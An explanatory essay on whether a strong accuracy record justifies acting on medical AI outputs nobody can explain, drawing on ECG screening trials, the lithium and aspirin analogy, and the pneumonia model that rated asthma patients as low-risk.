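# Can reliability and accuracy justify acting on AI outputs that no one can explain?

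## The question and the terms it needs

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems give outputs that are usually right but that nobody, including their makers, can explain. Clinics and hospitals have started to use such systems, and philosophers, doctors and lawyers disagree about whether a good record is enough to justify acting on the outputs.

In a randomised trial in American primary care, family doctors had to decide whether to act on AI results that no one could explain. A deep learning program, which is software that has learned patterns from a large set of past recordings, analysed patients' electrocardiograms (ECGs), ten-second traces of the heart's electrical activity. A positive result meant that the patient probably had low ejection fraction, a condition in which the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out too small a share of its blood with each beat. The condition is treatable,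 and doctors often miss it. The doctor then received an email suggesting an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan that measures the pumping directly. Barry, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, spoke to 29 clinicians who had received such results. Some found the results hard to pass on to patients, partly because deep learning could not provide an explanation for them. One balked at phoning a patient out of the blue to suggest heart failure "because a computer said so".

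The program's record is good. *A Review of the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Electrophysiology* (2026) reports that, in a test on 52,870 patients, it caught 86.3% of those with a seriously low ejection fraction and correctly cleared 85.7% of the others. In a trial of 120 care teams and 22,641 patients, teams that received the program's results diagnosed low ejection fraction in 2.1% of their patients, compared with 1.6% under usual care, according to *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare*.

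Scholars disagree about whether the doctor may act on the email. One view is that rigorous evidence of accuracy is enough, as it is for drugs whose workings nobody understands. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, trace this view mainly to the ethicist Alex John London. Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024) defend the opposing view in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*. They argue that patients must be able to see that a treatment decision fits their own values, and that a program that offers no rationale makes this hard to see. Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI has to be explainable and found neither a consensus nor movement towards one.

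### What makes a system a black box

People can see the inputs and outputs of a black box, or opaque system, but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) takes up the sociologist Jenna Burrell's distinction between three sources of opacity. A company or a state may keep the system's workings secret. The person looking may lack the technical training to understand them. Or the system may be so large and complex that no expert can follow it, even with access to all its code and numbers.

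The sources of opacity matter because they call for different remedies. Disclosure ends secrecy, and education or a hired expert makes up for missing skill, but neither helps with complexity. For example, ECG-FM, a program that reads ECGs for low ejection fraction, is open-weight. Anyone can download the numbers its training produced, but the numbers don't show a reader why a particular trace scored high. As Blackman and Veerapen point out, one could in principle describe the inner workings of even the most complex program completely, but the description would be too long and unwieldy for a human to understand.

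Durán and Jongsma imagine stopping a running algorithm at an arbitrary moment. No person or group could account for its current state, reconstruct the previous one, or predict the next. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, add that the difficulty arises at two stages. Experts cannot explain how the training data led to the program's final settings, since small changes in the data, even in their order, can alter the result. They also cannot explain why those settings turn a particular input into a particular output, since there may be millions of settings. *A New Biomarker of Aging Derived From Electrocardiograms Improves Risk Prediction* describes a further difficulty with ECG programs. Their output rests on all the information in the trace, so there may be no single feature for a cardiologist to point to.

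A commercial product can be opaque in all these ways at once. When a patient hears that "nobody can explain it", the obstacle may be a trade secret, which is a different problem.

### Simple models and added explanations

An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can follow how it reaches each output. A short decision tree is the usual example. It applies a chain of rules, and a doctor can check each one against her patient.

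A post hoc explanation uses a second method to account for a black box's output after the fact, without changing the black box. This method works from the black box's record of inputs and outputs, and its account approximates what the black box did. Saliency maps, for instance, colour the parts of an image that most influenced the result. Shapley additive explanations (SHAP) show how much each feature contributed to the difference between one patient's prediction and the average prediction.

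Something of the kind exists for low ejection fraction. *An explainable artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram analysis model* (2023) describes a random forest, a program that pools the votes of many decision trees, trained on 29,907 ECGs. SHAP, applied to this model, identified six ECG findings, including low voltage in certain leads and a prolonged QT interval. Seven cardiologists read ECGs significantly better after watching a video about these criteria. But the findings explain the random forest's predictions, and they do not show what the deep learning program in the primary care trial detected.

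Critics reject approximate explanations of a model because they differ from the model itself. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that a perfectly faithful explanation would equal the original model, so nobody would need the original. Hatherley and colleagues reply that an approximation can still help its users. They cite an experiment in which radiologists using a black-box model identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when they also had saliency maps. They also cite studies in which explanations made human–AI teams perform worse, so the effect seems to depend on the setting.

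Writers use "explainable" and "interpretable" inconsistently. *Guiding principles for the responsible development of artificial intelligence tools for healthcare* (2023) calls a system explainable if people can understand its internal logic, and interpretable if they can understand the cause of a decision. Other writers swap the two words or treat them as synonyms. Whatever the terms, a model that people can follow from the start differs from a separate explanation of a model they cannot follow.

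### What "accurate" means

Accuracy is how often a system's outputs match the answer that counts as correct, called the label, on a stated set of cases and by a stated measure. For the ECG program, the label comes from the ejection fraction on an echocardiogram, and someone has to choose the cut-off. The primary care trial counted an ejection fraction of 50% or less as low, while the version cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a cut-off of 40%. A patient at 45% would therefore count as having a low ejection fraction under the first cut-off but not the second.

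The choice of measure is easiest to see with round numbers. Suppose a program screens 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill.

| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| No alarm | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of ill patients who get an alarm, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients who get none, here 810 of 900, also 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are right, here 90 of 180, or 50%. A doctor who receives an alarm from this program should therefore think the patient as likely to be healthy as ill, even though the program scores 90% on both of the usual measures.

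Overall accuracy is the share of all 1,000 patients whom the program classifies correctly, which is (90 + 810) / 1,000, or 90%. Classifying everyone as healthy would also be 90% accurate, because it would be right about the 900 healthy people, but it would miss all 100 ill ones.

Positive predictive value depends on how common the illness is, which doctors call its prevalence. The formula is

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)).

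If only 10 of the 1,000 patients are ill, the same program raises 9 true alarms and 99 false ones, so about one alarm in twelve is right.

The same pattern appears in real data. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* (Bollmann, Pradler and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of an FDA-cleared ECG program on 13,960 patients from four American health systems. Sensitivity was 84.5%, specificity 83.6% and positive predictive value 30.5%, so roughly seven alarms in ten were false. These figures imply that about 8% of the patients had a low ejection fraction and that the program's overall accuracy was about 84%. Declaring every heart normal would have been 92% accurate, but nobody would prefer that rule, because the program is meant to find the 8%. A normal result was right 98.4% of the time, which is why Bollmann and colleagues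 see it as a way to put off scans for low-risk patients.

Most programs compute a score for each patient and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. Two more measures concern this score. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC, or AUROC) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The cleared ECG program had an AUC of 0.919, so it would score a patient with a weak heart above one without about 92% of the time.

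A program is well calibrated if its predicted risks match how often patients turn out to be ill, so that about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk are ill. AUC does not measure calibration. If every patient's score is halved, the ranking stays the same and so does the AUC, but a patient whose real risk is 40% now appears to have a risk of 20%. A doctor could still use the halved scores to decide whom to scan first, but not to weigh a patient's risk against the side effects of a drug.

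### From accuracy to reliability

All these measures describe one set of cases. Reliability is a system's tendency to give correct outputs across the range of conditions in which people will use it, and a test score alone can't establish it. Evidence for reliability comes from validation, which means testing a system for its intended use on cases that were not used to build it. Distribution shift, a difference between the test cases and the ones the system now handles, is a constant threat to reliability.

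The ECG programs show how much the two can differ. In the test that Bollmann and colleagues report, health systems supplied 16,000 recordings, and 2,040 of them did not meet the program's input requirements. Sensitivity was 84.5% with those recordings set aside, but 76.5% in an analysis that accounted for them. In a separate comparison, an independent team could obtain only 4 of 51 published programs for testing, so it could not check the other 47. The 4 programs performed less well on patients with atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heartbeat.

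Accuracy also does not guarantee benefit to patients. Bollmann and colleagues note that the primary care trial was not designed to show that patients stayed out of hospital or lived longer. Evidence of such benefits is rare. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* list held 1,614 devices in September 2026, as Mesko (2026) reports in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency warns that the list is not comprehensive, and it has no column for whether anyone can explain a device's outputs. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) looked for trials of the devices cleared up to December 2025. Lunde could link 34 of them to a registered prospective trial and found three that had been evaluated on outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital.

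### Reasons, justification and accountability

Suppose someone examined how the program works and found that a slight delay in one part of the trace had raised this patient's score. That would be part of the mechanism, the causal process by which a drug or a system produces its effect. To decide what to do, the doctor would still need justifying reasons, which are considerations that count in favour of an action. Two reasons to order the scan are that about three alarms in ten are right and that the condition is treatable. Other considerations count against it. One clinician in the focus groups put the cost at several thousand dollars, and another had received an alert for a patient with end-stage liver failure. None of these considerations depends on how the program works inside. Hatherley and colleagues report that critics of post hoc explanation make the same point, that an account of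 how a model reached its output does not show that anyone should accept the output.

Epistemic justification entitles someone to believe an output, and moral justification entitles them to act on it. Durán and Jongsma hold that a reliable process is enough to justify belief even when nobody can follow it, a view called computational reliabilism. They say it is not enough to justify action, and give the example of a program that detects a raised risk of late-onset sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately to be safe. Others would wait for the first symptoms, also to be safe, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both groups believe the prediction but disagree about which risk to take with the child. A more accurate program would not settle that disagreement unless it was never wrong.

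People are accountable for their conduct if those affected can demand that they justify it, and if they face consequences when they cannot. This does not require them to understand their tools fully. Durán and Jongsma observe that doctors are accountable for using MRI scanners whose inner workings they could not fully explain. The comparison may not hold for AI that no one can explain, since the engineers who build scanners can explain them.

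Doctors in the ECG trial could face demands for a justification from patients and as part of the trial. One clinician imagined a patient asking, after a positive result, "if you're such a great clinician, how could you miss this?" Doctors who decided against an echocardiogram the program recommended received follow-up emails until they gave a rationale, while those who ordered it were not asked for one.

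## Lithium and aspirin, drugs prescribed before their mechanism was known

Doctors have long prescribed drugs without knowing how they work. People who think a good record is enough to justify acting on a black box often cite these drugs. If a patient may take a pill because trials show it helps, they argue, a doctor may act on a program's output because tests show it is usually right. Stier (2026), in *Lost in digitalization*, calls this the "proof is in the pudding" argument and thinks it fails.

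In 1899 the German company Bayer began selling aspirin, which is related to compounds in willow bark, an old remedy for fever and pain. Nobody knew how it worked until 1971, when the British pharmacologist John Vane found that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances that contribute to pain, fever and swelling. His finding also explained why people who take a lot of aspirin can develop ulcers, since some prostaglandins protect the lining of the stomach.

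Lithium came into psychiatry by accident. The Australian psychiatrist John Cade suspected that patients with mania, a state of extreme excitement and overactivity, had a toxic substance in their urine. To test this, he injected guinea pigs with compounds of uric acid, including a lithium compound he chose because it dissolves easily. The animals became lethargic. Cade then tried lithium on patients and reported in 1949 that it calmed them. Trials followed, and the FDA approved the drug for mania in 1970. Lithium interferes with several enzymes inside nerve cells, but researchers have not agreed on which of these effects steadies mood. The harmful dose is not far above the useful one, so patients need regular blood tests.

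Few people think doctors were wrong to prescribe aspirin before its mechanism was discovered in 1971, or that psychiatrists should stop prescribing lithium until its mechanism is known. The dispute is about whether it is also acceptable to act on AI outputs that no one can explain.

### London's argument

The ethicist Alex John London published the best-known version of the argument in 2019. It has these steps:

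1. A person can know that something works without knowing why. Aristotle contrasted the empiric, who has learned from experience that chicken keeps people healthy, with the theorist, who knows only that lean meat does. The best expert has both kinds of knowledge, but someone who can have only one will usually succeed more often with the empiric's.
2. Explanations are good grounds for trust where people understand nearly all the relevant causes. Structural engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know its materials and loads and can calculate how they interact.
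3. Medicine has no such knowledge. Doctors use treatments whose workings nobody understands. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and half of those that reach the last stage of trials fail, although researchers usually had a theory of why they should work.
4. Plausible theories have led doctors to harm patients, and it took careful trials to expose the errors.
5. Clinical judgement is itself often opaque, even to the clinician.
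6. Testers can measure and improve the accuracy of a program more easily than that of a clinician.
7. Patients pay for less accurate methods, human or computerised, with missed illnesses and needless tests.
8. So, without firm assurance that some other benefit makes up for the lost accuracy, a blanket preference for simpler models is a "lethal prejudice".

London supports the fourth step with three cases in which a doctor could have given patients a clear but wrong explanation of a treatment. For decades surgeons treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy, which removes the chest muscles and nearby lymph nodes along with the breast. They believed that cutting out as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer returning, but trials eventually showed that this was false. Later, some women with advanced breast cancer received doses of chemotherapy high enough to destroy their bone marrow,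 followed by a transplant of their own stored marrow. The theory was that more of the drug would kill more of the cancer, but this treatment also failed in trials. In the Carotene and Retinol Efficacy Trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to protect them. Those people developed lung cancer and died more often than the comparison group, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

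These were false theories about disease, whereas an explanation of a black box describes software. London's worry still applies, because a person who can follow a model may mistake its associations for causes. He makes this point about a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. In his view, the lesson is to use predictions only for decisions they have been tested on.

Doctors often have to guess how far a trial's result applies to a patient who is older or sicker than the people in it. A doctor may be unable to say which details guided her judgement, and an equally qualified colleague might decide differently. A year earlier, London's *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* had cited decades of work by the psychologist Paul Meehl and others, who argued that simple algorithms often beat clinicians at specific diagnostic and predictive tasks. London called clinicians'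 continued overconfidence a "potentially lethal hubris". This is good evidence that doctors should sometimes defer to a tested rule, but weaker evidence for black boxes, since the algorithms that did so well were simple.

Blackman and Veerapen add that, by some estimates, up to two-thirds of patients have a symptom that doctors never manage to explain in biomedical terms. Doctors therefore often work without knowing the mechanism.

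London wants more than a high score before doctors act on a program's output. He wants regulators to limit each system to named tasks on which researchers have established its accuracy and reliability, much as a drug's approval names the illnesses it treats. Developers should test on several data sets as varied as real clinics, and should look for the conditions in which performance breaks down. Before clinics adopt a system, researchers should compare it with standard care in prospective trials, which enrol patients and then follow them. These trials should measure results that matter to patients, such as survival or complications. After adoption, someone has to keep auditing the system as clinical practice changes. In his earlier essay, London also asked for independent testers and for regulators who enforce strict standards.

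Lunde's search found only three AI devices that researchers had evaluated on outcomes of this kind, so on a strict reading of London's argument, doctors may rely on very few of the products now on sale. Anyone who cites lithium to defend a device supported only by a test score leaves out the evidence that lithium improves patients' outcomes.

### Trials of things that change

In *Can we test AI like we test drugs?*, Ratti and Zuchowski examine London's argument by analogy. According to London, drug research and machine learning both find associations without showing what lies behind them, rely little on theory, and are opaque. London argues that because randomised trials get round these difficulties for drugs, they should do the same for software. The philosopher Thomas Reid reasoned the same way in 1785 when he argued that other planets resemble Earth and so may well have inhabitants.

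An inference like this is safe only if the features that drugs and software share make trials likely to succeed. Ratti and Zuchowski doubt that they do. Drug trials succeed despite the missing theory and the opacity, so finding the same gaps in software does not guarantee that trials will succeed there. Ratti and Zuchowski still use the comparison as a source of research strategy, because it suggests a way of testing software that people then have to try out and adapt.

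Drug trials may also be informative partly because, as Stier notes, a drug's mechanism is constant. A drug may affect two people differently, but only because their bodies differ. Software can change. Stier distinguishes locked systems, which their makers freeze once the output is satisfactory, from adaptive systems, which keep adjusting to new data after a regulator has approved them. A trial of an adaptive system tests a version that may no longer exist by the time a doctor reads the results.

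Regulators could allow only locked systems and treat each new version like a new drug. That would be slow and expensive, but it would not require anyone to explain an output. Stier replies that the data going into a locked program can still change. Future programs may search many databases before recommending a treatment, and nobody can be sure that a locked program will process new kinds of data as it did the old. Blackman and Veerapen quote another critic who makes a similar point, that drug trial results usually carry over to ordinary practice, while software can do much worse in a different hospital in the same city.

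Blackman and Veerapen answer that such failures come from the quality of the program and its training data. Doctors can spot the danger if makers are open about how they built and tested the program. Explaining each output would not remove the danger, because a wrong answer can come with a sensible-looking explanation. Drugs' effects are also less constant than Stier's contrast suggests. An antibiotic's molecule stays the same while bacteria become resistant to it, and doctors learn of this by monitoring infections.

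However, monitoring detects errors only after they occur, and explanation might reduce that delay. Ratti and Zuchowski discuss a program that diagnoses Covid-19 from symptoms such as fever and loss of smell. The virus mutates and those symptoms become less common. Someone who knew that the program relied on loss of smell could predict the errors as soon as doctors described the new variant, but someone who didn't know would have to wait for wrong diagnoses to appear. Hospitals therefore have a reason to audit opaque programs more often, and some patients will be harmed before an audit catches the problem.

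### What the prescriber knows about her patient

Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, calls the comparison with lithium "inapt" for a different reason. A psychiatrist who prescribes lithium knows which facts led her to do so: her patient has unstable moods, the trials included people of his age and sex, and a known share of them improved. If he belonged to a group the trials had barely covered, she could decide against the drug. A black box may estimate how likely a treatment is to work, but she cannot tell which facts about her patient produced the estimate. Even if she had a list of the ages and ethnic groups in the model's data, Chan argues, she would not know whether the model gave those features any weight.

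Blackman and Veerapen reply that a doctor can compare her patient with the people in the training data, just as she would with the people in a drug trial. This seems right, though incomplete. The psychiatrist doesn't know whether age changes how lithium acts in her patient's brain either. She knows that the drug has worked in people like him, and she could learn as much about a program from its results for people like him.

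Those results matter more than a list of who was in the training data, since a program can do badly even on a group that its makers included in large numbers. The published ECG programs discussed earlier performed less well on patients with atrial fibrillation. A doctor who knows this can give less weight to the result for such a patient, even if she doesn't know what the programs detect. London would add that the doctor's own account of why she chose lithium may be a rationalisation after the fact.

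Chan's objection is stronger when the software chooses a treatment. He would allow doctors to use black boxes in two situations. One is when the patient is so ill that there is little to lose and consents to it. The other is what Chan calls the "co-pilot" use, where a doctor can sometimes confirm a program's suggestion herself, as a writer can see that a spelling checker has caught a mistake.

Suppose a program recommends a drug. If published trials show that the drug works for the patient's illness, the doctor can look them up and use the program as an aid to her own judgment. If the trials were about some other illness, they don't help her, even if the participants resembled her patient, and she has only the program's output to go on. Yet much of the appeal of such software is that it could find treatments no doctor would have thought of.

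A defender of London could say that researchers can test the program itself in a trial where some doctors follow its recommendations and others do not. The trial would provide sound evidence about the practice of following the program, but it would not show that each recommendation is good, because a program that does well on average could still give terrible advice for a few patients.

Stier argues that repeated experience can show that a system has proved successful for a patient population, but not for a particular patient who has never been treated on its advice. Stier thinks this gap between population and patient may be negligible when people understand the algorithm at least roughly, but becomes hazardous when nobody understands it at all.

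But psychiatrists face the same gap with lithium. It helps some patients greatly and others hardly at all, and nobody can reliably predict who will benefit. Psychiatrists therefore monitor the patient and stop the drug if it does not work. Whether doctors can be as cautious with software depends on what it predicts. An echocardiogram soon reveals whether an ECG alarm was right. If a program forecasts that a patient will die within five years, no scan can confirm it, and doctors will have acted on the forecast long before anyone knows whether it was right.

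### Knowing how a machine fails

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that drugs are the wrong comparison, because medicine demands more understanding of some tools than of others. People take pills at home, but only specialists may operate a radiography machine, since it can go wrong in ways that the operator has to control. Cinà and colleagues think software is more like the machine. Blackman and Veerapen, who do not think medical AI has to be explainable, concede that while doctors who read MRI reports may not understand the scanner, the radiologists who interpret the images understand the physics.

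One reply is that a person can know how a tool fails without knowing how it works. Doctors know that a dehydrated patient on lithium may build up a poisonous level of the drug, and they knew how to watch for poisoning long before anyone proposed a convincing account of how it affects mood. London's requirement that developers find the conditions in which a program fails would give clinicians a comparable list of risks for software.

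The reply is good but incomplete. Doctors know that lithium leaves the body through the kidneys, which helps them foresee which patients are in danger. An engineer who understands a machine can likewise anticipate failures that have not turned up in testing, which a list of known failures would miss.

Blackman and Veerapen prefer to compare black boxes with clinical practice guidelines, which doctors consult when choosing a treatment. About half of the recommendations in these guidelines rest on expert opinion alone. Doctors weigh them along with everything else they know and can depart from them, and Blackman and Veerapen say doctors could treat a program's output the same way.

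This fairly describes how doctors use guidelines, but it is a weak defence of black boxes. A doctor who doubts a guideline can ask the experts for their reasons and argue with them. And if half of the recommendations lack evidence, that shows medicine tolerates unsupported advice, which doesn't help someone who wants to justify black boxes by the evidence that they work.

Cinà and colleagues also question whether the tolerance for unexplained drugs is worth imitating. Doctors accept such drugs for now, but researchers should still try to find out why they work. The history of aspirin supports both points. Doctors were entitled to prescribe it before Vane's 1971 finding, which was valuable because it explained the harm to the stomach as well as the relief of pain. Cinà and colleagues call the choice between testing and explaining a "false dichotomy", since a hospital can ask for both.

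London need not disagree with that, because he objects only to giving explanation priority over accuracy. The two sides disagree about whether developers should use explanations to discard clinically implausible models before testing them on patients. Cinà and colleagues suggest doing so because trials are expensive and slow. London would see this as repeating the mistake of surgeons who found the theory behind radical mastectomy plausible. A filter based on what experts find plausible would let through some bad models and discard some good ones. Blackman and Veerapen cite a finding that clinicians struggle to tell accurate AI predictions from inaccurate ones, which points the same way. On the other hand, developers already have to choose which models are worth a trial, and it would be strange to forbid them to examine how the models work before choosing.

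### The reason for the prescription

Nobody can explain how lithium works, but a psychiatrist can fully explain why she prescribes it. She listens to her patient, learns about his past episodes, diagnoses bipolar disorder and chooses a drug that has helped other people with the same illness. The unexplained part, what lithium does in his nerve cells, comes after that decision.

With a black-box diagnosis, the unexplained step comes before the doctor's decision. If the patient asks why his doctor thinks he is ill, she can tell him how often the program is right, but not what it found in him. A psychiatrist can have a good reason to prescribe lithium without knowing how it works, but it is much less obvious that a doctor can have a good reason to act on a diagnosis no one can explain.

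Chan's broader case against black boxes depends on this difference. He argues that doctors must be able to explain diagnoses and recommendations to treat patients effectively and with respect. A patient who can ask how the doctor reached an upsetting diagnosis is less likely to deny it, and one who understands the reason for a treatment is more likely to put up with its side effects. Chan cites research in which patients kept to their treatment better when their doctors answered all their questions. This research supports answering questions, but it doesn't show how many patients would ask how an algorithm works, or would be dissatisfied with an honest account of its track record.

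A defender of London could reply that a track record can be a good reason to act. A doctor who gets an ECG alarm can tell her patient how often such alarms are right and that an ultrasound scan will show whether this one is. Her reason for ordering the scan is as complete as the psychiatrist's reason for prescribing lithium.

Blackman and Veerapen also point out that doctors often make a diagnosis of exclusion, settling on an illness because they have ruled out the alternatives. But a doctor who does this can list what she ruled out and how. The comparison with drugs therefore works best when an AI output prompts a further test. It works less well when the output is the diagnosis, and worst when the program also picks the treatment, because the program's track record is then nearly all the doctor can offer as a reason.

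### What the comparison takes for granted

Hatherley (2023), in *Data over dialogue*, a doctoral thesis critical of medical AI, concedes that the comparison with drugs is a reason not to ban all opaque systems. That seems right. Anyone who would forbid a program solely because nobody can explain its outputs would have to say why lithium is acceptable. The differences between drugs and software are reasons for extra testing and for care about particular uses, rather than for a total ban.

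The charge of lethal prejudice needs a further assumption, which Hatherley also identifies. It presupposes that doctors who insist on interpretable models have to give up accuracy. Blackman and Veerapen offer a short mathematical argument that they do. Let A be all the programs that could perform a task, and let E be the explainable ones among them. Since E is part of A,

best performance in E ≤ best performance in A.

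A rule that permits only explainable programs can never improve on the best result available without the rule, but it may match that result, and hospitals choose only among programs that exist. Cinà and colleagues cite a stroke-prediction model that matched the most accurate machine-learning algorithms and was as easy to follow as the scoring methods doctors already used. Where such a model is available, nobody loses by giving up the black box, and London's argument gives no reason to keep it. He was arguing against a blanket preference for simpler models that ignores how they perform.

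London also assumes that patients chiefly need better medical results from a diagnosis. Sparrow and Hatherley (2019), in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, accept the comparison with drugs if only outcomes matter, but point out that patients also want explanations and that justice may require them. London thinks that restricting software to tested tasks makes its users accountable, because it stops them from hiding behind the software to impose arbitrary preferences on patients. That would protect patients from hidden misuse of the software, but a patient who asked why her doctor believed she was ill would still learn only how often the program had been right about other people.

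## The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk

Critics of black-box models often cite a mid-1990s pneumonia study in which researchers decided not to use their most accurate models on patients because nobody could tell what the models had learned. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe that decision in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* and reanalyze some of the same data with a model that people can understand.

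The project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat low-risk patients at home, which costs less and is safer for them. Neural networks, the type of program used in deep learning, predicted best. On one data set they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard method that weights each feature and adds up the results. On a second data set their lead was only about 0.02.

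Another method in the comparison produced plain if-then rules, one of which rated patients with a history of asthma as less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other patients.

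The researchers inferred that the neural networks had also learned this rule. They did not find it inside one, although London and others often tell the story that way. They knew several ways to remove it, such as deleting the asthma field or retraining the network without asthma patients, but they worried more about patterns they had not noticed. If pregnant women also received more aggressive care, for example, a network might advise sending them home. So the researchers chose logistic regression, which had learned the same thing about asthma but had a negative weight that anyone could see and change.

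### A model that people can read and edit

Two decades later Caruana and colleagues went back to the second data set, which covered 14,199 patients. Each record held 46 features, from age and heart rate to blood tests and X-ray findings, and 10.86% of the patients had died. The researchers trained several models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. They did the same for a larger problem, predicting which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days of leaving it. These are the AUCs:

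| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The last two are the readable ones. An additive model draws a separate curve for each feature, which shows how many points a given value adds to the patient's risk score or takes away from it. The version with pairs also has a few heat maps for features that matter in combination, such as age and cancer. The score is the sum

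risk score = baseline + points for each feature + points for each chosen pair,

and a fixed formula turns it into a probability:

probability of death = 1 / (1 + e^(−risk score)).

A score of about −2.2 corresponds to a risk of 10%, roughly the average in these data. A fever above 41.5°C adds a point or more, which raises an otherwise average patient's risk from 10% to at least 23%.

The new model's curve for asthma pointed down, so it had learned the old pattern too. Caruana and colleagues could delete the curve or redraw it to point up. They also saw that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk. They suspected the same cause, since these patients may get more care and get it earlier. The researchers in the 1990s had not noticed either of these two patterns, although they had readable models too. A readable model lets people see such faults, but only if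 they look in the right place and know enough medicine to recognize them.

### Right about the risk, wrong for the decision

Caruana takes the case to show that a good score can hide a dangerous rule. In a 2017 talk, he imagined a model trained on a million patients that reached an AUC of 0.95 on test data. He said it would not be safe to use until a human expert could understand and edit it (Caruana, 2017).

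London thinks the model made no mistake. It estimated how likely patients were to die given the care that hospitals normally provided, and on that question its low estimate for asthma patients was "actuarially correct". Other patients' outcomes also reflected their treatment, so asthma was not a special case. A hospital could have used the scores to find people who did badly under standard care and might need more of it. Using them to decide who should get hospital care would have been dangerous, because that decision depends on a patient's risk without treatment, and the records showed deaths after treatment. London proposes restricting a model to decisions for which researchers have tested it.

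I think these accounts of what happened are compatible. Caruana and colleagues also say that the pattern was true of the data, and they warn readers not to interpret their curves as causal. The disagreement is over the remedy, and it depends on whether testing would have caught the fault.

London adds that with fuller records of treatment, even a simple program would have learned how dangerous asthma is without intensive care. That seems optimistic, because if hospitals sent nearly all asthma patients to intensive care, the records would include few who didn't go, and those few were probably the ones their doctors thought least ill.

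### What kind of test would have caught it

The usual test, which uses patients set aside from the training data, would not have exposed the error. The test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients, so those with asthma had also gone to intensive care and tended to survive. A model that had learned to rate asthma patients as low risk would score slightly better on this test than one that had not. Records from other hospitals would not help either if doctors there treated asthma in the same way.

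Testing the model's intended use requires changing what happens to patients. The cleanest trial would admit people or send them home at random, whatever their condition, but no ethics committee should allow that for patients whom doctors believe to be in danger. Caruana and colleagues say that randomising care to get unbiased data is usually unethical. A more acceptable trial would give the model's advice to some hospitals but not others, and count deaths in both groups.

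Even this trial could miss the fault. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each group has 2,000 patients, 100 of whom have asthma. Five of those 100 die under normal care, and 15 die if doctors follow the model and send them home. At the death rate in Caruana's data, about 217 patients would die in each group anyway, and two groups treated identically could easily differ by 20 deaths. Ten extra deaths would not stand out, and any benefit to other patients would hide them further. Researchers would see the difference only if they compared the asthma patients separately. They would probably think to check asthma in a study of lungs, but the team in the 1990s was worried about a fault nobody had thought of.

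London's standard requires a trial that compares the model with normal care on outcomes that matter to patients, so he would not have allowed hospitals to rely on the neural network without one. But the 1990s researchers were already planning a clinical trial, and they had to decide which models were safe enough to enter it. London's standard can't be used to make that decision, because the evidence it requires comes from the trial. Reading the learned rules exposed the problem before any patient was at risk. This is the strongest support I know for the proposal by Cinà and colleagues that developers should discard implausible models before testing them on people.

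Some easier checks, though, don't require anyone to understand the network. A hospital could run the model on each new patient without showing doctors the scores. Staff would soon notice that it gave low risk scores to a group of patients whom doctors were rushing to intensive care. Researchers could also change the asthma field in a patient's record from "no" to "yes", leave everything else alone, and see whether the predicted risk fell. With 46 features, they could do this for every one of them in an afternoon.

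The silent run reveals only rules that conflict with what doctors already do, so it would miss a mistake that doctors share. Changing one field may miss a pattern spread over several fields. These records, for example, also listed wheezing, which could partly stand in for asthma. This check also works only where each input means something by itself, unlike a single pixel in a chest X-ray.

A model that experts can read still needs a trial. An expert who sees that asthma lowers the risk score has to decide how far to raise it, and the data include too few untreated asthma patients to settle this. The corrected model would probably do a little worse on the standard test but be safer in use, and only a trial could confirm that it was safer.

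### Whether a readable model costs accuracy

London's charge of lethal prejudice assumed that interpretable models are less accurate, and Rudin denies that they usually are. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) reports her view that simple models can match deep neural networks when the data consist of meaningful features, as medical records often do. She also argues that small differences between algorithms matter less than what researchers learn by reading a model, because they can then clean up the data and build a better one. She therefore holds that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision until someone has shown that no interpretable model does as well.

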